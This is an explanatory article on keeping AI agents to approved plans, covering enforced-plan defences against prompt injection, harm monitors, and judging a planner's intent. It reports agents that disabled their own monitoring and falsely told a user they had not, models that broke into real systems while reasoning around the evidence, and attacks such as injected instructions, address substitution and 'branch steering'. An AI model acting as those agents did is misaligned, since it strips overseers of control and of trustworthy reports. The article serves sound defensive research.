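An agent that can still see its plan may fail to carry it out. Developers often delete old messages from an agent's history when it gets too long. In another test by Mehta and Datta, agents completed 57% of household tasks with their full history and 22% when they kept only their instructions and four recent messages. Agents that also kept the plan completed 21%. The migration agent would have the same difficulty. Its six steps do not record which batches it has copied, so an agent that lost this information could copy some records twice while trying to follow the plan.

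The software between the model and the computer can introduce deviations too. A tool call passes through several programs before it runs, and any of them may alter a quotation mark or a special character. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 commands from real coding sessions and public records, and found that Claude Code's command tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, special character sequences or long text. He and colleagues had already found that agents with perfect plans often supply the wrong arguments, but the software can also alter correct ones. A reviewer who blames the model for such an alteration may try to improve the plan or train the model to follow it, but neither will fix the error.

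### The strongest current models

Most of these studies used small or older models. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) measured plan adherence in much stronger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The agents had to build 3D browser games from written specifications, starting with an empty folder. They first wrote a detailed plan and then carried it out over several hours, typically making about a thousand model calls.

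Bai and colleagues divided each run into quarters, sampled up to eight actions from each quarter, and had another model judge whether each action followed the original plan. On the largest games, the share of actions that did so was:

| Model | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
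| Kimi K3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |

Nearly all of the unplanned work still served the task, and someone had approved much of it after the agent wrote its plan. Bai and colleagues call this adaptation and recommend judging a long run against its current goal instead of its first plan.

These figures are far higher than Oota's, but the two studies measured different things. Bai and colleagues checked whether the agent's actions belonged to the plan, while Oota and colleagues checked whether the agent had carried out every planned step. An agent that did half its plan and then stopped could score 100% with Bai's method but would fail Oota's. An agent that completed its plan and also deleted an unrelated database would pass Oota's check. Bai's method could detect the deletion, but only if it was among the roughly 8% of actions sampled.

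The results also exclude work that the main agent delegated to other agents, because the reviewing models disagreed too often about whether that work followed the plan. The results are good evidence that strong models can keep working on a plan for hours, but weaker evidence that the models complete every step or never do anything unapproved. Bai and colleagues did not test any models from Anthropic or Google.

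A high average can also hide a serious deviation. If 99% of the migration agent's 400 calls follow the plan, four do not. Those four might be harmless disk-space checks, or one might be a deletion like the single call that destroyed the PocketOS database.

### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents, during internal coding work, weakened the systems that monitor them. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC report in The Pulse of NH, one agent had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the history of a workplace chat. It treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The other agent was migrating a program and removed its connection to a monitoring system so that the new version would match a reference copy. It then falsely told the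 user that it had not removed the connection.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two of the models that Bai and colleagues found to follow their plans very consistently. The two incidents show how an agent can exceed its authority while apparently following instructions, but they do not contradict that finding or show how often this happens. If the migrating agent's plan had contained the step "make the new version match the reference copy", an adherence check might have accepted the removal of the monitor as part of that step.

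Both agents considered whether they should preserve the monitoring, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI said the behaviour might be a "benign" form of persistence, but had no satisfying explanation for it. An explicit instruction to leave monitoring alone would have removed the ambiguity, but someone would have had to foresee the problem to write one.

Users may be especially likely to miss deviations of this kind. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from what people expect, such as exceeding their authority or misreporting what they did. The failures these users considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. The user in OpenAI's second case could not have found the problem by asking the agent, because the agent's answer was wrong. To find it, someone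 had to compare the old program with the new one or check whether the monitor was still connected.

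## Systems that hold an agent to its approved plan

Most of the agents that researchers have tested for plan adherence had their plan only as text in a prompt. Such a plan is advisory, because nothing stops the agent from making a call that the plan does not contain. With an enforced plan, an ordinary program outside the model holds the plan and checks every call the model requests against it. If the migration agent tries to delete an unrelated database between its fourth and fifth steps, the program will refuse the call, whatever the agent's reasons.

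Oota and colleagues built executors that impose a plan's structure, and these helped agents finish more tasks. Security engineers usually enforce plans to defeat prompt injection instead, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or file and an agent that reads them follows them as if they came from its user. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", explains that a model receives its user's request and the outside text as a single stream, and no known method reliably makes it obey the request while ignoring instructions in the outside text. He adds that a detector with a 99% success rate is not good enough, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

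### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. One of their six designs is a strict form of plan-then-execute. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. An enforced run would go like this:

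1. The planner receives the user's request and a description of each tool, but no calendar entries, emails or other outside text.
2. It writes a plan with two calls. The first reads today's calendar, and the second sends an email to John Doe's address, with the body left blank.
3. The controlling program stores the plan and accepts no further changes. If a person has to approve the plan, they do so now.
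4. The program reads the calendar, and a model turns the entries into the body of the email.
5. The program sends the email and stops. It refuses any call that is not in the plan.

Suppose a stranger has sent the user a calendar invitation containing an order to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The assistant reads it at the fourth step, after the plan is fixed, so the order cannot add a third call. But it can still change what the model writes in the email to John Doe, which might say that the user is resigning.

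In the example, an attacker might try to change either the control flow or the data flow. Control flow is which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is the information that moves into and between those calls, such as the text that ends up in the email. Fixing the plan protects the control flow but not the data flow. Even the control flow is unprotected if the user pastes an attacker's text into the original request, because the planner reads that request.

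Some systems enforce less than this. A tool filter lets the model choose the tools it needs at the start and disables the others, but the remaining tools may be enough for an attack, since an assistant that has to email John Doe can also email a stranger. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) found that a significant number of attacks succeeded against this defence. *PlanGuard* (2026) adds a separate planner to an ordinary agent. The planner receives only the user's instruction and the tool descriptions, and it lists the actions the task should need. When the agent attempts an action, a program compares the tool and its arguments with the list and allows the action if both match an entry exactly.

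### CaMeL: the plan as a small program

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, introduces CaMeL, which protects data flow as well. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model writes the plan from the user's request without ever seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model that cannot call any tools reads that text.

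In CaMeL, the plan is a program in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language. Suppose the manager in charge of the database migration asks an agent to send the migration report to the auditor, whose address is in the handover notes. The privileged model might write:

```
notes = read_file("handover_notes")
address = ask_reader("Find the auditor's email address", notes)
report = read_file("migration_report")
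send_email(to=address, body=report)
```

The second line calls the quarantined model. The privileged model never receives the address that the quarantined model finds, and uses the name `address` in its place. An interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line, fills in the value later.

Willison's original design would have stopped there, and Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out its weakness. An attacker who can edit the handover notes can replace the auditor's address with their own. All four lines still run in the right order, but the report goes to the attacker.

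CaMeL's interpreter therefore attaches labels to every value. One label records the value's sources, and another records who may read it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, call these labels "Sources" and "Readers". A value computed from other values inherits their sources, so `address` carries the label of the notes it came from. The labels in this example might be:

| Value | Sources | Readers |
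|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file that many people can edit | Company staff |
| `address` | The same file, through the quarantined model | Company staff |
| `report` | A file that only the manager can edit | Company staff and the auditor |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function written in advance. The policy receives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, and allows or blocks the call. A policy for `send_email` might require that the address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read the body. Here the address comes from a file that many people can edit, so the interpreter blocks the email or prompts the manager to approve the address.

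The table shows what each layer of protection would do in five situations:

| What goes wrong | Fixed plan only | Fixed plan with labels and policies |
|---|---|---|
| The notes contain an order to email the customer list to a stranger | No such email, because the plan has no such call | No such email |
| An attacker replaces the auditor's address in the notes | The attacker receives the report | The interpreter refuses or asks the manager |
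| The report contains a wrong row count | The auditor receives the wrong count | The auditor receives the wrong count |
| The planner picks last year's report | The auditor receives the wrong report | The auditor receives the wrong report |
| The plan should have removed customers' names first | The auditor receives the names | The auditor receives the names, if the policy lets the auditor read the report |

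In the last three rows, the system carries out a mistaken plan, or a sound plan with bad contents, exactly as written. Enforcement can even make a bad plan more harmful. If the migration plan has no backup step, an agent with an advisory plan might make a backup anyway, but an agent held to the plan could not.

### Task success with and without enforcement

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with recent models. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated offices, banks and travel agencies, and 35 goals that an attacker might pursue through hidden instructions. In their version, one agent gives subtasks to several specialised agents, each running CaMeL. They measured task success without attacks present, and used no policies, so the results show the effect of fixing the plan:

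| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91% | 84% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% | 24.6% | 0.4% |

Fable 5's task figures exclude 52 tasks it refused, possibly because the benchmark looked like an attack. The older models lost about half of their successes, while the two newer ones lost much less. Writing a complete plan in advance is difficult, and some models do it better than others.

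CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task success by 13 percentage points and showed no security benefit against these attacks, since none succeeded even without it. However, the attacks did not adapt to the model's defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt broke through every leading model they tried. CaMeL's protection of control flow does not depend on the model recognising an attack, so it is more likely to hold against a new one.

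Adding policies reduces task completion further. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 67% of the runs without policies and 38% with them. Some tasks require the agent to make a payment based on a file it reads, and a strict policy forbids that flow of information.

Garby and colleagues built a similar agent, Randori, that completed 75% of tasks with its checks always on. Before the agent reads any untrusted data, its planner can specify in the program that a particular untrusted value will be accepted for a particular purpose. Randori's score was twice that of CaMeL with policies. CaMeL without policies scored 67%, but with only 16 tasks, the difference between that and Randori's 75% could easily be chance. Attackers succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs across three models. In both of those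 runs, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one if the user has told the agent to pay whatever bill is in the file.

Fixing the plan early should defeat about two-thirds of the attacks in the experiment, even without labels. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack needed a tool call or file access that a plan for the user's task would never contain. For example, an attack that needs a money transfer should fail if the plan is only to summarise recent payments.

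The one exception was a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that would run whichever tool the file named, so without policies an attacker could run tools of their choice. This was possible even though the interpreter enforced the plan perfectly, because the plan permitted almost everything.

### Checking the program before it runs

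A plan written as a program is harder for a manager to read than six steps in English, but software can check it. CaMeLoT, a system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on CaMeL, checks the plan before the agent calls any tool. It translates the program into a set of states and the possible moves between them. A model checker, software that examines every path through those states, then tests whether the plan obeys given rules.

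The rules are formulas about the order of events. One that would suit the migration is:

**A**[¬delete_old **U** compare_copies]

**A** means "on every path", ¬ means "not" and **U** means "until". The formula requires that, on every path, the agent not delete the old database until it has compared the two copies. Rules can also require something to happen eventually. In a computer security scenario, Nikolaou and colleagues required an agent that opened an incident ticket to resolve the incident or pass it to specialists. CaMeL's own policies cannot express this easily, because each one checks a single call as the agent makes it.

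If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns a path that violates it, and the planner uses that path to repair the plan. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose most of the rules because CaMeL could not express them, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but doesn't measure how often real plans break such rules.

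CaMeLoT could check 22 of 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo using only the plan. The other six depend on facts known only when the agent runs, such as who can open a shared file at that moment.

### Gaps in the enforcement

CaMeL's protection of data depends on the interpreter labelling every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases in which it does not. In one, a program sets the variable `rich` to true, then changes it to false only if a secret bank balance is below some threshold. The interpreter updates labels only on the lines it runs, and it skips the change when the balance is high. With one extra variable in between, `rich` then keeps its public label even though its value reveals that the balance is high, and the program can email it to anyone. To rule out such mistakes in their own interpreter, Garby and colleagues wrote it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer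 can check, and proved that secrets do not leak in this way.

Another gap opens when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three CaMeL agents to send a coworker called Julie a summary of a company's job applicants. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. One database entry contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

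The coordinating agent put the summary, with the order still in it, into its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, read the order before writing its plan, and included the extra email in it. Each agent followed a plan that it had fixed before calling any tools, yet the applicants' details reached the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by making agents send instructions and data separately, so that the receiving planner sees only the instructions. In their tests, no attacks succeeded, compared with an average of 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. GPT-5.5's task success fell further, from 73% to 66%, while Fable 5's stayed at 84%. This problem matters whenever a planner passes subtasks to worker models, because each worker that makes its own plan adds another point where untrusted text can be mistaken for an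 instruction.

### Plans that meet a surprise

Most of the ordinary task failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw with CaMeL happened because the planner had to fix its plan before seeing any data. Sometimes it became clear only from a tool's result that another action was needed, and by then the plan could not change. In other runs, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates. The program that had called the agent continued because its planner had not anticipated the substitution.

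A planner can prepare for surprises by adding branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner, which never sees the screen itself, writes a program that queries a quarantined model about details such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and includes a branch for each answer. These plans averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used but that a reviewer would still have to read.

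Even so, the plans often failed. Foerster and colleagues tested the system on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The system completed 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. The higher figure is relevant in practice only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt and the failed ones do no damage, which may not be true on a company's live systems.

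Branches also let an attacker influence which path the agent takes, even though the attacker cannot add a path to the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". They put fake cookie banners inside advertisements, and the agent clicked on them because its plan contained a routine for closing cookie banners. The click took the agent to the attacker's website.

No set of branches covers every possible failure. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent with a strictly fixed plan can keep repeating the same failed call and never finish. In some tasks, each repair also changes what fails next. The migration agent might fix the phone number format and then find that the new database rejects some dates, which nobody could have seen while the first error was stopping the job. The position paper concludes that general-purpose agents need to replan, and that the difficulty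 is doing so securely.

Replanning is risky because the planner needs a report of what went wrong, and that report may contain an attacker's text. *Kaer* (2026) restricts these reports to a fixed list of conditions that the designers choose before deployment, and limits the repairs each condition can trigger. If the migration agent's list had 16 conditions, such as "disk full" or "format rejected", each report would convey at most four bits. An attacker who controlled a worker could falsely report a full disk to make the agent switch to another server the designers had allowed, but could not use the report to name a server of their own. However, an honest worker that met a problem not on the list would have no way to describe it.

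### How often to replan, and who approves it

An agent that replans more often does not necessarily perform better. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, play a survival game and explore networks of connected points. In different runs, it wrote a plan at every step, at fixed intervals such as every four or eight steps, or not at all. Across 100 runs of each kind, it did best at intermediate intervals. In the networks, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path most often, apparently because it kept changing its plan. The pattern was similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a third game.

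Paglieri and colleagues explain this as a balance. A new plan is worth making if the expected improvement in results exceeds the cost in computing, time and instability. They represent the cost of instability as:

instability cost = *k* × *f* × (1 − *Q*)

Here *f* is how often the agent replans, *Q* is the average quality of its plans from 0 to 1, and *k* is a constant. Replanning twice as often doubles the cost unless the plans are perfect. Paglieri and colleagues did not measure these terms directly, but the formula is consistent with the agent's wandering.

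Telling the models to plan only when necessary did not work, because they tended to plan always or never. With training, a much smaller model learned when to plan and slightly outscored the 70B model while producing 85% fewer tokens. Even this model completed only 20% of its plans, and it dropped 41% because circumstances had changed. These were small models playing games, so the percentages may not apply to a strong agent working on a database. But they suggest that an approved plan may often go out of date before the agent finishes it.

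Requiring approval for each new plan takes up a person's time. Suppose the migration agent replans every 20 calls, and the manager takes half a minute to read each plan. Over 400 calls, the manager spends ten minutes reading but has to be available throughout the run. If the agent replans at every call, the manager has 400 plans to approve, which takes more than three hours. Each approval then covers a single action, and the manager can see the results of earlier actions before deciding, so this is live monitoring even if each request is still labeled a plan.

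Frequent requests for approval encourage people to approve without reading. Willison warns that someone who has to confirm every email and every file may start saying yes to everything, and most participants in He's experiment trusted flawed plans after seeing only six. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tries to reduce the number of requests. Its agent writes a full plan at the start, records what has to change and why whenever new information affects the plan, and has instructions to choose the route that needs the fewest approvals. The record would help an auditor, but the instructions could lead the agent to choose a worse route because it needs less approval.

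Replanning also takes computing time. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, calls its planner again at every step while hiding untrusted results from it. Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to computer use and measured a token overhead of 29.6 times, compared with 1.88 times for a single plan written in advance. The adapted version completed 33% of 60 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 42% for the single plan. Calling the planner more often did not help, perhaps because the planner still had no access to the screen.

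### What approval means in current products

An "approve" button on a plan may or may not restrict what the agent does next. In a system like CaMeL, approval could hold the agent to the plan, because the interpreter runs only the approved program. But the reviewer would have to read code or trust someone's summary of it.

Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Microsoft released in 2025, holds its agents to the plan less strictly. The user can edit the plan, a list of steps in ordinary language, before approving it. A coordinating model then works through the steps and needs the user's permission to switch to a new plan or to take certain actions that are hard to undo. Within each step, however, the models choose their own clicks and commands, which the approved plan does not specify.

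The plan mode in Anthropic's Claude Code, as it worked in 2025, restricts the agent mainly before the user approves a plan. Until then, the agent can read files but not edit them. After approval, the user's general permission settings determine which actions need further approval. No program compares the agent's actions with the plan, so the plan is only advisory. If the user has also turned on automatic acceptance of edits, they may see no further requests before the agent changes the files. Running destructive commands himself therefore protects Grigorev more than reading the plans does.

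## How harm can pass through a plan that looks innocuous

Holding an agent to its approved plan is useful only if the plan was safe to approve. A reviewer can understand every line of a plan and still approve one that leads to harm. The steps may be harmless separately but harmful together. The plan may leave a harmful choice to the executor, or rest on a false premise that the reviewer cannot check. The harm may also come only after the plan has ended. An ill-intentioned planner could cause harm in any of these ways, and an honest planner can do so by accident.

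### Steps that are harmful only in combination

Suppose one step of the migration plan restores the backup onto a test server, and a later step gives an outside contractor access to that server to check the applications. Both steps are ordinary, but together they give the contractor every customer's records. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, describe the same pattern in an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the company. In their 357 recorded runs, once an agent working on a communication task had reached even a mild level of risk, it had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, while the chance stayed below 5% in technical tasks.

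A complete plan shows both steps together, but the combination is harder to see when someone approves the steps one at a time, or when they belong to different plans. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much it helps to see the whole series. They used 582 harmful tasks, each divided into three to thirteen requests that look innocuous separately, and 583 harmless series for comparison. A language model played the agent, and other models, called monitors, watched for harm as each conversation unfolded. A separate set of runs contained prompt injections. These are the best results for three monitors that used the same model, with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless runs:

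| What the monitor judged | Divided tasks flagged | Divided tasks first flagged at the right time | Injections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The intent of the whole series | 96% | 17% | None within the limit |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole series | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |

Monitors did clearly better on divided tasks when they saw the whole series. But the monitor that judged the intent of the series did very poorly against injections, where its lowest false alarm rate was 63%. The monitor that judged the agent's actions in the context of everything before them did well on both.

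Timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful, but no later than the tool call that completes the harmful goal. Nearly all the mistimed flags were too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag can still prevent harm, but a monitor that flags preparation will also interrupt a lot of legitimate work. One model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated all its tools, so results on real runs may differ.

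In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could stop an agent in time in 1,139 simulated runs where risk builds up gradually. They marked the turn with the first sign of danger and the turn at which the harm would become irreversible. GPT-4o, the best of 16 mostly older models, stopped the agent between those points and named the right type of risk in 40.74% of runs. It stopped the agent too early in 31% and too late in fewer than 1%. Many of the smaller models relied on alarming words and lost most of their ability to anticipate harm when the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones. Such models may be poor at reviewing plans that look innocuous, because those plans contain few alarming words.

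In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a guard for risk that accumulates over a run. A small neural network keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the run. Before each action, the network predicts the state that would follow and produces two scores. One estimates whether the action itself would cause harm, and the other whether the run is heading towards harm. The guard averages the second score over recent steps, so that several weak signs can add up, and combines it with the first. It blocks the action if the first score is high, and pauses the run if the combined score is high.

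To train the second score, Lin and colleagues gave the harmful action a target of 1 and also gave targets to the three steps before it:

target = e<sup>−(d − 1)/1.5</sup>

Here *d* is the number of steps left before the harmful action. The targets for the three steps before that action, counting backward, are 1, 0.51 and 0.26. The guard therefore learns to react to preparation, but less strongly the further away the harm is.

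DreamGuard caught 96.3% of the harmful runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones when tested on SafetyDrift runs it had not seen in training. It typically intervened three or four steps before the harmful action. Every detection and false alarm rate in this test is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that the test used only about 27 harmful and 27 safe runs, and that DreamGuard missed one harmful run and wrongly flagged one safe run. Lin and colleagues count any stop before the harmful action as a success, however early, whereas Pramod's measure would penalise some of these stops.

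DreamGuard did less well on three other benchmarks, which mostly contain immediate hazards. It caught 74% to 77% of harmful runs, with false alarm rates of 10% to 29%. On one of these benchmarks, a version without the running summary caught every harmful run but also flagged 74% of the safe ones, so the summary mainly helped DreamGuard recognise that a suspicious action was harmless. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard raised the number of harmful cases that ended safely from 9 to 35 out of 48. The number of harmless tasks the agent completed fell only from 49 to 47 out of 52.

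### A harmful choice left to the executor

A plan is short partly because it leaves choices open, and one of the options may be harmful. For example, the approved step "Copy the records across in batches" leaves open how the migration agent converts phone numbers that are in the wrong format. It could use a script on the company's own server, or it could upload the customers' numbers to a free conversion website, which would give them to strangers.

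Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested agents on 300 computer tasks with innocent instructions. The harm depended on what the agent encountered or how it did the work. For example, a document that the user wanted to send to someone outside the company might contain passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks, where a task counted if any of three attempts was harmful. Agents caused harm much less often when Ding and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make the harmful purpose explicit, so the models could recognise many of these harms when the instruction revealed them but often missed them during the work. Their refusals came mostly in the first few steps, before the danger had appeared.

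Someone who reviewed only the instructions for these tasks would have had nothing to object to. A more detailed plan with a step to check for passwords might help with the document, but the planner would have had to think of that step before opening the file.

### A premise that the reviewer cannot check

A plan whose steps all look reasonable can still cause harm if the planner is wrong about the situation. Suppose a database migration plan treats a server called "staging" as a spare copy and wipes it to make room for the new database. If one of the company's applications still saves orders there, the wipe destroys live data. A reviewer who reads only the plan cannot discover this, and the server's name gives them no reason to examine the server itself.

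Security tests at Anthropic provide a real example of a false premise. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a piece of secret text. The instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) records that neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew this. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a real public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it.

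Nobody reviewed a plan in these exercises, but a reviewer would have started from the same false premise as the model, that the registry was simulated. A plan to publish the package there could therefore have looked acceptable as part of an attack exercise.

Anthropic's first account, in July, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The September assessment was more critical. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to judge whether the systems were real, while the original model could ignore the question, as it did in 27% of its actions. But in another 72%, the original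 model described the results as part of the simulation. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to admit that it might cause harm, but no less likely to continue. It abandoned its original route only after reading an unambiguous statement that a particular machine was on the public internet. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. A correction at the planning stage may therefore have little effect hours later.

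The instructions never specified which systems the models could attack, so the exercises also left a harmful choice open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because its name nearly matched the fictional target's. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model used the company's system. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which it did so from 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

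### Harm that comes after the plan ends

To copy the records, the migration agent needs an account with full access to both databases. Suppose it creates one, finishes all six steps, and leaves the account in place because no step removes it. All the customer records have arrived safely, but months later an intruder, or the agent on another job, could use the account to take them.

A plan that looks innocuous can allow harm later through anything that outlasts it, including permissions, scheduled programs, spare copies of data and new dependence on one supplier. If the plan leaves a user account open, for example, an auditor of the execution has an advantage over the plan reviewer because they can find the account by listing everyone with access. But the auditor cannot observe how the account will be used later, and may reasonably assume that somebody still needs it.

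A later plan can also make an earlier one more harmful. If next month's plan opens the database to the internet, the forgotten account becomes much more dangerous, and the new plan's reviewer may not know the account exists. Pramod and colleagues cite research in which only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught harm spread over several pieces of work.

### Honest omission and deliberate concealment

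The plan that leaves the account in place reads the same whether the planner left out the removal step by mistake or on purpose. The damage may also be the same, but the remedy differs. An honest planner will usually add the missing step if the reviewer asks what will happen to the account. A deceptive planner may give a false answer, or add the step and pursue its aim another way.

Some evidence suggests that questions and corrections help agents that have been misled but have no harmful goal of their own. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that reads each step an agent proposes. It can approve the step, refuse the task, or explain what is wrong and request a revision. In prompt injection tests with four agents, the attackers' average success rate fell from 74% to 10%, while the agents' success at their legitimate tasks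 rose from 28% to 69%. These agents had a legitimate goal to return to once the guard had pointed out the problem, so the tests do not show how a planner with a harmful goal would respond.

The Anthropic incidents fall between honest error and deceit. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. But Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when told that its answer would stay private, compared with 13% otherwise. Its explanations were therefore not a reliable guide to its situation, even though Anthropic found no sign that it was knowingly lying.

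### How much a plan can reveal about intent

Reviewers who worry about concealment are trying to tell whether a plan came from an honest planner or an ill-intentioned one. How well they can do this depends on how differently the two planners write. The total variation distance, *D*, measures that difference. For any group of possible plans, such as all those that do not name a server for the backup, each planner has some probability of writing a plan in the group. *D* is the largest difference between the two probabilities across all such groups. It is 0 if the two planners write every plan with the same probability, and 1 if they never write the same plan.

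A reviewer who sees only the plan has to choose a group of plans to flag. The detection rate is then the ill-intentioned planner's probability of writing a plan in that group, and the false alarm rate is the honest planner's. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest plans that the reviewer passes:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate)

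= ½ × (1 + [detection rate − false alarm rate])

≤ (1 + *D*)/2

The last line follows because the difference between the two rates is at most *D*. If *D* is 0, the limit is 50%, which anyone can reach by tossing a coin. If *D* is 0.1, the limit is 55%. A more intelligent reviewer cannot exceed this limit, because it depends on the plans, not the reviewer.

Suppose honest planners name the backup server in 60% of their plans, ill-intentioned planners name it in 50%, and their plans are otherwise alike. Then *D* is 0.1. The best rule is to flag every plan that omits the server. It catches 50% of the ill-intentioned planners' plans and passes 60% of the honest ones, so its balanced accuracy is 55%. If one plan in a hundred came from an ill-intentioned planner, only about one flag in 80 would be correct.

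More plans from the same planner can raise the limit on balanced accuracy, unless *D* is 0. With ten independent plans and a *D* of 0.1 for each, the distance for the whole set is at most 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.65, so balanced accuracy can be at most 83%.

The limit applies only to judging intent. A reviewer can still reject a plan because it would give a contractor access to customer records, regardless of who wrote it or why.

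Adding the trajectory can raise the limit but never lower it, because a reviewer who has both documents could always ignore the trajectory and apply the best rule for the plan alone. If the trajectory increased *D* from 0.1 to 0.6, the limit would rise from 55% to 80%.

A reader may judge a record less accurately when it contains more information. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it saw just the instructions, tool calls and results, but only about 1% when it could also read the model's reasoning. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

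### Harm has to pass through the instructions

Suppose an ill-intentioned planner has no tools and can only write subtasks for worker models. Suppose also that the workers are honest, see only their own subtasks and cannot coordinate with one another. The planner can then affect the world only through its written instructions. Whether a particular model is trustworthy enough to be a worker is a separate question.

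If an ill-intentioned planner writes exactly what an honest planner would write in the same circumstances, the workers will do what they would have done for the honest one, and the bad intent will make no difference. If *D* for the complete instructions is 0.1 in every set of circumstances, no harmful result can be more than 10 percentage points more likely than it would be with an honest planner. Similarity to an honest planner therefore makes an ill-intentioned planner hard to identify but also limits how much it can raise the probability of harm. An increase of 10 percentage points would still be a lot if the harm were the loss of every customer's data.

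The argument works fairly well for steps that are harmful in combination. The restored backup and the contractor's access both have to appear in some worker's instructions, so a reviewer who reads all the subtasks together has a chance to notice the combination. The workers have little chance, because none of them sees both steps.

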